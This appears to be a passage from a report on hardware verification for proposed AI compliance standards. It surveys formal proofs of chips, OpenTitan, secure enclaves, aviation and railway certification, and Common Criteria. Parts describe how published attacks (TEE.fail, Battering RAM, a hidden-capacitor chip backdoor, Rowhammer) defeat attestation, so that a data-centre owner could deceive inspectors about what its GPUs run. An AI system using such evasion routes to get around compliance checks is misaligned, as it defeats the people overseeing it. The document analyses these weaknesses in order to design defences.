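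CHERI uses capabilities, as seL4 does, but the processor protects them instead of the kernel. A CHERI capability is a memory address stored with the range of memory it can be used to access, a set of permissions, and a tag that programs cannot forge. A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one cannot have a wider range or more permissions. Researchers have proved security properties of this kind from the formal specification of a CHERI instruction set.

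Those proofs protect a real device only if its circuit follows the specification. Ploix and colleagues showed that, however long the processor runs, it sends memory exactly the sequence of reads and writes that the specification prescribes. They mostly used *k-induction*, in which a tool proves that a property holds for the first k clock cycles, and that whenever it has held for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one.

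The work uncovered about 30 bugs, four of which let a program gain access that its capabilities did not allow. One was in the check for every memory read and write. To see whether an access of w bytes at address a stayed below the upper limit t, the processor compared a with t − w. With t = 0 and w = 4, t − w should be −4, but the circuit's arithmetic had no negative numbers, so the result wrapped around to 2^32 − 4. A capability that should have allowed no access could therefore pass the check for almost any address.

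Another bug appeared only if a program jumped outside its permitted range and an interrupt arrived before memory had responded to the jump. The designers had left out a check because they believed an earlier stage made it unnecessary. Tests rarely produce this combination of events, although they would probably have caught some of the bugs, and the design was still immature.

The proof itself has gaps. Ploix and colleagues did not attempt conclusive proofs for multiplication and division, the kind of operation that went wrong in the Pentium. They excluded debug mode, and they assumed without proof that the processor and the specification start in matching states after a reset. They also had to trust Jasper, a large commercial verification tool, and a prototype program that translated the specification into Jasper's input language. This trusted computing base is much bigger than the short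 proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. Some research tools for hardware already produce certificates that a small program can check, and a standard could require such certificates.

RISC-V International, the industry body that maintains the RISC-V instruction set, adopted an official formal model in 2020. Groups that want approval for an extension must now add the extension to the model, although some have received waivers. The xv6 proof ends at this model, and Ploix and colleagues worked from a specification in the same language as the model. In principle, engineers could join two such proofs into one chain from an operating system's console down to a circuit. But xv6 needs a 64-bit processor with virtual memory, and Ploix and colleagues' processor is 32-bit and has no virtual memory.

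### Spectre: correct processors that leak

A processor can follow its specification and still reveal secrets. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. To save time, a fast processor predicts which way a program will branch and executes instructions on that path before it knows whether the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, so registers and memory hold exactly what the specification prescribes. But the discarded instructions may already have changed the cache in a way that depends on a secret, which allows the same kind of timing leak that seL4's proofs cannot rule out.

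Instruction set specifications leave out timing, so proofs that a processor meets its specification, including the one for CHERIoT-Ibex, cannot detect timing leaks. A separate project, VeriCHERI, checked the CHERIoT-Ibex circuit directly against security properties, without using the instruction set specification. It found that a timing attack could in principle reveal a small amount about any word in memory, even though the processor does not predict branches. Formal methods can therefore find timing leaks if someone writes a property that forbids them, such as requiring two runs that differ only in a secret to take the same number of clock cycles.

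This is much harder for a server processor, which has several layers of cache and many kinds of prediction. Manufacturers leave software developers to prevent some of these leaks. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research on tracing the memory accesses of protected virtual machines, classes the techniques as known and outside the company's threat model. AMD advises developers to write code whose running time does not depend on secrets. A standard that relied on such a chip would have to require this of the proof checker and any other program that handles keys.

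### OpenTitan, an open root of trust

OpenTitan is a root of trust with a public design. Its processor is Ibex, the design that Microsoft extended with CHERI, and it also has cryptographic circuits and protected storage for keys. Google spent seven years developing it with outside partners, and the non-profit company lowRISC maintains it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that Chromebooks containing an OpenTitan chip made by Nuvoton were on sale. Google expected to install the chip in its data centres later that year.

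When the chip starts, it runs a program that the factory wrote permanently into its memory. This program computes a short fingerprint of the next software stage and checks a signature on it. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* specifies support for a conventional signature scheme combined with one designed to withstand quantum computers. OpenTitan's *ROM_EXT* explains that the next stage checks the owner's first program and locks down access to critical parts of the device before handing over control. The chip can also produce attestations.

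The basic guarantee in OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* is that only code signed by the owner or the *silicon creator*, the trusted party that set up the chip at manufacture, runs before the owner's code. OpenTitan therefore uses the signature method and does not require proofs. The owner's control over updates, which Google advertises as a benefit, would be a weakness under a compliance standard, because the owner could sign a forbidden program and run it.

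OpenTitan reserves some stages for the silicon creator, and the owner cannot change them. A standard could put a proof checker in one of these stages, but every owner would then depend on whoever held the creator's signing key. A checker in permanent memory would avoid that dependence, but nobody could fix its bugs with an ordinary update. For versions that form part of a larger chip, OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes how to patch the permanent code, a mechanism intended for rare and critical bugs. Examiners would have to scrutinise this mechanism as closely as the checker, since anyone who could install a patch could bypass the check.

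Most of the evidence that OpenTitan works comes from tests. Google runs more than 40,000 every night and reports that they cover over 90% of the lines of the design and over 90% of the behaviours that engineers have listed for testing. Ploix and colleagues still found two bugs when they formally verified the ordinary Ibex core, which had been extensively tested. One was more or less harmless. The other affected the rules on which memory the processor may run code from. After a certain instruction changed a rule, the processor applied the old rule to the next instruction. The researchers did not consider this a significant vulnerability. Their proof excluded a set of optional bit-manipulation instructions that OpenTitan's version of Ibex includes, and another group found a bug in that set.

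The IEEE Computer Society summarises work by Meza, Restuccia and colleagues on the controller for OpenTitan's write-once memory. The researchers turned the controller's security requirements into formal properties about where information may flow. This revealed a potential leak, which the OpenTitan team then patched.

Neither kind of work covers an attacker who opens the chip, so the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested manufactured chips. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how the institute's staff exposed the silicon, measured it for side channels, and tried to cause errors with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The institute calls OpenTitan's security model robust, but its account doesn't list the attacks that succeeded or the effort each took. Google and lowRISC took part in the project, and lowRISC supplied special test software,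 but outsiders can repeat the experiments because the partners published both the design and the test tools.

OpenTitan's developers are also preparing it to be built into larger chips, as it would have to be for use in an AI accelerator. In October 2025 the company Rivos completed a layout of Darjeeling, a version designed for this purpose. Engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre processors.

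### From the layout to the silicon

Once engineers have a circuit description they trust, equivalence-checking software can prove that the gates generated from it compute the same functions. Other programs check that the layout connects those gates correctly. These tools treat each wire as either 0 or 1, but a real wire's voltage takes time to settle. Engineers rely on simulation and measurement to show that it settles before the next clock tick.

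An attacker can exploit this simplification during fabrication. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack, demonstrated at the University of Michigan in 2016, that adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a chip. The capacitor gains charge each time the processor runs a rare instruction, and after enough repetitions it opens a backdoor. The capacitor does not appear in the circuit description, so every proof about that description remains valid. Ordinary factory tests are unlikely to trigger the backdoor, because they are designed to find accidental defects and would have to repeat the right instruction many times.

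Examiners can take a chip apart layer by layer and use a microscope to compare it with the layout, but this usually destroys the chip. They can inspect only a sample, so they must assume that the factory made the rest the same way. Sampling is more likely to catch a change to the whole production run than a few chips swapped on their way to a particular customer. Tegmark and Omohundro want protected factories and a secure record of each chip's history after manufacture, which would add the factory's machines and staff to the trusted computing base.

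The simplification to 0 and 1 can fail even in a chip that nobody has altered. Rapid, repeated reads of one row of memory cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports two such attacks on graphics cards. One of them, GeForge, gave the attacker full control of the computer containing the card. A proof that one program cannot change another's data normally assumes that memory keeps whatever was last written to it, which is false on hardware with this weakness.

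### Confidential computing on AI servers

Cloud companies already sell a form of attestation for AI workloads. In *confidential computing*, a processor runs a program inside a *trusted execution environment*, or secure enclave. The hardware encrypts the program's memory to protect it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and signs an attestation of what is running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia offer this on server chips. It is close to what a compliance standard would need, because it is meant to let an outsider check what a data centre is running without trusting its operators.

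Researchers broke these protections several times in 2025 with cheap equipment. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than 50 euros that sits between the processor and its memory. Their attack, Battering RAM, used the device and brief physical access to a server to reach memory that Intel's and AMD's enclaves should have protected. KU Leuven warns that data-centre maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

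Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, which also works with the newer DDR5. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, and one version fitted in a briefcase, according to Goodin (2025) in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which is hard for an intruder to get but which the server's owner already has.

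TEE.fail defeated attestation as well as secrecy. The researchers extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, which an attacker can use to produce a genuine-looking report from an unprotected machine. Nvidia's attestation scheme was vulnerable partly because it relies on the protected virtual machines of Intel and AMD, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains. Nvidia's reports also did not identify the virtual machine using the GPU, so an attacker could present a valid report from somebody else's GPU. The owner of an AI data centre could use these weaknesses to tell an inspector that its GPUs were running approved software while they ran something else.

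The makers mostly replied that physical attacks lie outside their threat models. Intel repeated its earlier statement of this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk. But makers can choose to fix attacks outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack that the company also considered out of scope.

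Their position is reasonable for a customer who rents servers from a reputable cloud company with guarded buildings and wants protection from hackers. But customers could easily have expected more. Goodin found Nvidia material that promised protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers", and more than a dozen organisations that made confusing or false claims about enclaves. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. He is right in the case of a compliance standard, because the server's owner may be the adversary and can open it at leisure.

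The underlying weakness comes from a compromise over cost. The enclaves encrypt memory so that the same data, under the same key, always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can learn from the repetitions. Intel's first enclaves used a stronger method that varies the ciphertext, but they protected at most 256 megabytes, and servers may need to protect terabytes. Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the total cost of ownership. A standard could require buyers to pay for that protection, or it could require a physical barrier, such as the tamper-resistant enclosure in FlexHEG, a proposed design for AI chips.

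A standard would also have to require access to designs that makers currently keep secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it works before they could assess its security. Certification by a laboratory with confidential access could help, but some certified security chips have turned out to have serious flaws.

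### The proposal's unsolved hardware problems

Tegmark and Omohundro's list of research problems includes four that correspond closely to these failures. The most basic is a formal theory of physical devices. Any device only approximates the computation engineers describe it as performing, and the theory should bound the error and use that to bound the device's behaviour. The proof for CHERIoT-Ibex is progress on digital circuits, but it starts above the physical level, where this error arises. For Rowhammer, a useful theorem might state how often a program can read one row before a neighbouring bit may flip. Proving it would require measurements of the memory as well as mathematics, and the limit could change with temperature and age.

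Tamper detection requires a similar combination of proof and testing. The 2023 paper calls for proof that a device will detect every physically possible attack, using sensors for conditions such as temperature, pressure and magnetic fields. OpenTitan has circuits that raise an alert when they detect a fault and can then erase secrets or reset the chip. Engineers can prove that an alert always leads to the right response, but to prove that every attack raises an alert, they would need a complete model of what an attacker might do. Fraunhofer AISEC's tests cover specific attack techniques. A device on the memory connection, like those used in 2025, would be outside the security chip.

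The sensors must also be reliable. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several, since an attacker could falsify the signal from one. If at most one of three sensors is compromised, a majority vote provably gives the right answer. But the proof assumes that limit, which is harder to justify if all three share a power supply or can be deceived by the same false signal. TEE.fail proposes adding a server's location to its attestation, because a customer currently can't tell whether the server is in a guarded data centre or an attacker's basement. This would require a location measurement that the server's owner could not fake.

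The clearest progress by 2026 is on hardware designed for inspection. OpenTitan was still a development project in 2023 but is now a commercial chip with a public design and public tools for attacking it. A buyer can study the circuit description and commission tests of purchased chips. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and want a way to examine the finished hardware and be provably confident of finding any dangerous change, even one as small as the Michigan capacitor.

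## Aircraft and railways: evidence scaled to the harm of a failure

Nobody can prove that a finished aircraft is safe or that a finished chip has no hidden backdoor. Aviation regulators therefore require more evidence for systems whose failure would do more harm. This is the closest existing model for the "risk-commensurate specifications" in Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal, although aviation regulators mostly vary the evidence they require, whereas the proposal would vary the strictness of the specification.

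### From a failure to a grade

Engineers begin with a *hazard assessment*, in which they list the functions of the aircraft's systems, work out how each could fail, and class each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. A function can fail by stopping or by doing the wrong thing, and Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the second is often more serious. Safety devices need the same scrutiny because they may introduce new hazards, as an automatic system that puts out fires in the cargo hold may.

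The class of a failure determines how often regulators will tolerate it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the probabilities in the table below. The class also determines a *design assurance level* from A to E. For software, this level determines how many objectives the maker must meet under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. The counts of objectives come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software.

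| Effect of the failure | Class | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries, or much more work for the crew | Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
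| Discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | Minor | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) | D | 26 |
| Inconvenience | No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 |

With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. The FAA counts two failures as one if the maker cannot show that they are independent. It also wants makers to eliminate failures that nobody would notice, such as a backup that has stopped working. Where they can't, they should limit how long the failure can stay hidden, so that its hourly rate multiplied by that time is at most 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in a million hours would need a check at least every 1,000 hours.

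The one-in-a-billion figure dates from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That put the rate for all systems together at one accident per 10 million hours. The regulators later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided this rate equally among them, which gave each one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

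But the figure does not depend on the size of the fleet. Rushby's example is 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours. With 100 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at its limit, this fleet would have one catastrophe in its lifetime on average. A fleet 50 times larger, which is realistic for recent types, would have 50. The good safety record therefore suggests that real systems fail much less often than the limit allows.

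These probabilities cover only accidents, since the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage. Standards for smart cards and payment terminals instead grade a product by how strong an attacker it can withstand.

### What the levels demand

DO-178C sets objectives and leaves the choice of methods largely to the maker. For example, the maker must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At higher levels, people independent of the developers must do more of the checking. The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C, and level A has only two more than level B.

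One of those two is a demanding test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an aircraft may reverse its engines' thrust only if its weight is on the wheels and either the left or the right wheel is spinning. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Weight on wheels | Left wheel spinning | Right wheel spinning | Reverse thrust? |
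|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in the weight on the wheels, the first and third only in the left wheel, and the last two only in the right wheel. The two tests in each pair have different outcomes, so each condition can change the outcome by itself.

Rushby finds that this objective serves two further purposes. Engineers can meet it only if the requirements are very detailed, because they write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. It also exposes code that corresponds to no requirement. The version of the standard that Rushby examined did not state these purposes, so a maker proposing a different method could satisfy one of them and miss the others. He recommends that standards record the intent of every objective.

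DO-254 is the counterpart for electronic hardware and uses the same five levels. It treats a device as simple if tests and analysis can cover all its foreseeable operating conditions. Makers of more complex devices have to provide evidence about the design process. Levels A and B require additional assurance, for which formal methods are one accepted option. DO-254 works best for chips designed for aircraft, because buyers of off-the-shelf processors rarely see the design records. They have to rely more on the manufacturer's data, experience in service and their own tests.

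### Replacing tests with proofs

Testing to these standards is expensive. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, cite projects that spent up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. DO-333, a supplement issued with DO-178C, allows formal proof to replace some of the tests. Coverage measurements make no sense for a proof, which runs no test cases, so DO-333 replaces them with four activities:

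- Show that each requirement has a proof and that every assumption behind it is justified.
- Show that the requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- Show that the code's outputs depend only on the inputs the design intended.
- Find code that no requirement explains, by human review or another non-formal method.

These preserve the purposes Rushby identified in the coverage tests. They cannot show that the requirements include everything the aircraft needs, as Moy and Ledinot acknowledge.

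Airbus used this approach, which it calls unit proof, on parts of the critical software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer first writes a contract for each small function, stating what the function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its outputs. For a function that limits a rudder command, the contract might state that the output is always between −30 and 30 degrees, and equals the input if the input is already in that range. The engineer then writes the function in C and uses a tool to try to prove that it fulfils the contract. Airbus also analyses the compiled code to confirm that the proved properties still hold. Even with this extra work, the method took less effort than testing each function, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs after a change.

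The French manufacturer Dassault Aviation used proof to check that abnormal inputs could not break the flight control software of its Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. Engineers had previously checked this by hand, which took about a person-month for every release. Setting up the automatic analysis took about the same effort, so Dassault saved nothing on the first release but roughly a person-month on each later one. Both accounts come from employees of the companies and of firms that supply verification tools, who have an interest in the result. Still, the savings on later releases fit the experience with xv6, where the ability to repair proofs quickly made updates much less work.

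### The three-billion-hour test

A regulator that tolerates one failure in a billion hours might be expected to ask for a test that demonstrates it. A short calculation shows why this is impractical. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a test so long that software with a rate of one in a billion would have only a 5% chance of passing:

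> e^(−T / 1,000,000,000) = 0.05
>
> T = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours

That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the general rule in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. To support a failure rate of 10^−x per hour, a tester needs 3 × 10^x hours without failure for 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10^x for 99%. If the software fails during the test, the developers have to fix it and start the test again, because the fixed software is a different program.

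In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined a possible shortcut, in which developers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

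Simulation can run software faster than real time, which reduces the problem. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that confidence then depends on whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that judges the results is correct. The test inputs must also match those in actual use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode that switches on when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The software could run for years without failing, then fail for a new customer whose equipment occasionally sends that combination. An attacker would look for such inputs, so failure-free hours in ordinary use are weak evidence of security.

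### Process evidence and the failure rate

According to the FAA, nobody can test every state of a complex system, so makers should use disciplined development to find and correct errors, with more rigour where a malfunction would be more severe. Regulators therefore accept evidence about how the maker developed the software.

Regulators express the goal as a failure rate, but the objectives concern correctness, and Rushby asks how more evidence of correctness can show that failures are rarer. In Littlewood and Strigini's harsher paraphrase of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, a very low failure probability is required but nobody can prove that it has been achieved, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They admit that some people called this a caricature.

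Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, offer a way to close the gap. Let p be the probability that the software has no fault at all, and f the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

> p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n

If p is 0.99, this cannot fall below 99%, even over the hundreds of millions of flights in a fleet's lifetime. On this view, the additional work at level A increases p, and nobody has to measure the failure rate. A formal proof contributes in the same way, because it is evidence that there are no faults of a certain kind.

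The argument is sound, but someone still has to justify the value of p. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that recommended practices work, and complained that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out false. seL4's record of no functional correctness defects in its verified code since 2009 is the kind of evidence they want, but it comes from a single kernel.

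In 2011, Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. He credited the standards, but also thorough accident investigations, slow changes in design and a few experienced companies. An industry that adopted DO-178C without these advantages, such as one that replaces its chips every year or two, could not count on the same results.

### Safety integrity levels

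IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes its scope as roughly everything except avionics and medical equipment. The standard grades individual safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats, from *safety integrity level* (SIL) 1 to 4. It has separate bands for functions that act only on demand and functions that work continuously.

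| Level | Probability of failure on each demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

The level depends on how much the function has to reduce the risk. Suppose a reactor overheats once a year, and society will accept an explosion once in 5,000 years. The relief valve may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3. A tester could support that figure with 95% confidence after about 15,000 realistic demands without a failure. The highest failure probability allowed in SIL 4 would take only 30,000. Statistical testing is therefore much more practical for functions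 that act rarely than for those that control a machine continuously.

IEC 61508 nevertheless does not require makers to demonstrate the reliability of the software in a safety function. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an apparent oddity, because the function as a whole must meet a numerical target. The standard instead recommends development methods for each level. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still did not agree on what following those methods shows about reliability.

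European railways have their own standards: EN 50126 for the overall process, EN 50129 for signalling systems, and EN 50128 for software, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023. They use the same four levels and hourly bands. Systems that keep trains apart are usually SIL 4, and the software standard highly recommends formal methods at that level.

### Paris Metro line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Its software has to keep trains apart, stop them in time and prevent doors from opening at the wrong moment. Matra Transport, which built the control system, developed the safety-critical part with the *B method*, in which engineers write a mathematical model and then derive the program from it.

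A B model contains variables, an invariant that must always be true, and operations that change the variables. A simple model of a railway might record which train occupies each section of track, with the invariant that no section contains two trains. An operation moves a train into the next section only if that section is empty. The tool generates a statement to prove: if the invariant is true and the next section is empty, the invariant is still true after the move. If an engineer leaves out the condition, the statement is false and the proof fails. The engineers then add detail in steps, with a refinement proof for each step, as in seL4, until a program can translate the last version into ordinary code.

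Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method, later published figures for line 14 and for a driverless shuttle at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport:

| | Line 14 | Airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B model | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada code | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proofs that needed human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Human effort on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

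The developers skipped unit tests of the proved code. They reported no errors in it during later tests of the whole system or in the first years of operation.

Line 14's proofs took far less human effort than the 11 person-years for seL4, although the program was about ten times as long. Much of the difference probably arises because train protection is largely simple logic that its engineers designed for proof, while a kernel has to manipulate memory and hardware in complicated ways for speed. The line 14 figure also leaves out the work of writing the model.

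As with seL4, the proofs relied on a good specification and a working processor. They also relied on the program that generated the code. Matra ran the software on a *coded processor*, which stores check values alongside the data so that it can detect most execution errors and stop the trains. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe response.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Every later step depends on the class that engineers assign to a failure at the start. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On two flights, in October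 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. It assumed pilots would notice within seconds and respond with a procedure they already knew. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off. In the accidents, the pilots had to deal with several alarms at once while MCAS kept reactivating. During development, Boeing had also increased the distance MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without changing the classification from major.

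Classifying the failure as catastrophic would have ruled out reliance on a single sensor. The major class has no such rule and allows the failure about once per 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 350 aircraft, slightly fewer than were in service when regulators grounded the MAX, would fly that many hours in about five weeks at eight hours a day each.

The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that the code met those requirements would have succeeded. Moy and Ledinot had written in 2013 that errors in systems in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code. Meeting more DO-178C objectives might not have helped either, because they mostly concern whether the software meets its requirements.

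The assumption about pilots remains difficult to check. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. A maker may assume that pilots will respond correctly if they can recognise the warning and the response is not too much work. Under the 2024 guidance, makers should verify this assumption with pilots and human-factors specialists, and with simulator or flight tests where necessary. The guidance also implements Congress's instruction, in a law passed after the crashes, to document failures and pilot response times more clearly.

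### Who certifies

The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, after agreeing with the maker how it will show compliance. DO-178C is formally optional, but it is very influential because the authorities accept it. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, EASA expects a maker that uses DO-178C to satisfy every objective for the software's level.

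Checking all this takes more people than the FAA employs, so the agency delegates much of the work to the makers' staff. Rushby describes engineers, approved by the FAA but paid by the companies, who review the software at set stages of development. He acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest. The argument for the arrangement is that insiders know the system better than visiting inspectors and that more people can take part.

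The FAA can also authorise a unit within a company to act on its behalf, as it did at Boeing. It delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to this unit, and the FAA's own engineers did not fully understand how MCAS had changed. Delegation therefore worked least well where the FAA most needed to question Boeing's assumptions. The 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individual members of such units and penalises companies that interfere with their work. For critical or novel features, the FAA must now review the maker's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates certain decisions.

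European railway standards require an assessor who is independent of the development team, though the assessor may work for the same company if the safety authority agrees. Assessors need evidence they can review at reasonable cost. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) suggests that reviewing a safety argument should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it. Machine-checked proofs make this target easier to meet and leave assessors more time for the specification, the assumptions and the hazard class.

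## Smart cards, payment terminals and the EU Cyber Resilience Act: evidence scaled to the attacker

Aviation's failure rates cover only accidents, but anyone can buy a smart card or payment terminal and attack it in private. The standards for these products therefore grade them largely by how much effort a successful attack takes. An AI chip that enforced rules on its owner would face the same kind of attacker, usually with far more money.

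### Common Criteria and its seven levels

Common Criteria, or ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, describes its purpose as making the results of independent evaluations comparable. A *protection profile* sets out the security requirements for a kind of product, such as smart-card chips. A *security target* does the same for one product, and also lists the threats the product should resist and the assumptions behind its claims. The maker pays an independent laboratory to examine the product against its security target. A certification body, often a government agency, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

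A certificate therefore means little without the security target. Windows 2000 received one in 2002, at the fourth of seven levels. The profile used for the evaluation assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent, so the certificate was not evidence that the system could withstand attacks from the internet.

Common Criteria (2022) defines the seven *evaluation assurance levels* (EALs) as follows:

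| Level | Name | Main evidence added | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests and a search for publicly known flaws | No strength specified |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design and the maker's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests and controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code or circuit description, and a modular design | Enhanced-basic |
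| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions and well-structured internals | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal specification and a formal high-level design | High |

Semi-formal descriptions use a structured notation, such as state diagrams, while formal ones use mathematics. A smart card's EAL6 model might include the policy that no application can read another's keys. The maker would prove that every operation preserves this policy, as with an invariant in the B method. EAL7 also requires a formal account of how the high-level design corresponds to the specification.

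Even EAL7 requires only semi-formal descriptions and tests below the high-level design, not a proof like seL4's that the source code is correct. But that proof alone would not earn seL4 an EAL7 certificate, because the level also covers user guidance, the security of the development site and resistance to penetration tests, among other things. According to the standard, EAL7 is practical only for products with narrow security functions that suit formal analysis, and EAL4 is likely to be the highest level makers can afford for an existing product line. Makers of today's AI accelerators would probably have to redesign them to go much higher.

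Buyers can also require strong resistance to attack but more modest design evidence. The usual protection profile for smart-card chips requires EAL4 but replaces its attack tests with the tougher ones from EAL6. Certificates mark such upgrades with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+", so two products with the same label may have passed quite different tests.

A compliance system would probably combine a chip, a kernel and a proof checker from different makers. Separate certificates for these parts would not show that they are secure together. The standard has packages for evaluating combinations, but these cover attackers only up to the enhanced-basic level, because the evaluator sees too little of each part's design. The smart-card industry has a better method, in which the laboratory that evaluates the software receives a confidential report on the certified chip beneath it.

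### How laboratories score an attack

Laboratories measure *attack potential*, the effort that an attack requires, by adding up points. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices*, a 2025 draft from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, separates finding an attack from repeating it on another device. It assumes that whoever finds the attack writes instructions for others. The laboratory assigns points to each phase for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, equipment and access to samples it requires. The laboratory adds further points for any special samples that the maker lent it, such as chips with some defences switched off.

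In the following example from Thiebeauld (2015), a secure chip encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher. The attacker measures the chip repeatedly as it works and uses statistics to recover its key.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
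| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 26. On ENISA's scale, a product resists attackers with basic attack potential if its easiest attack scores at least 16. The threshold is 21 for enhanced-basic potential, 25 for moderate and 31 for high. This chip would pass the attack tests for EAL5 but fail those for EAL6.

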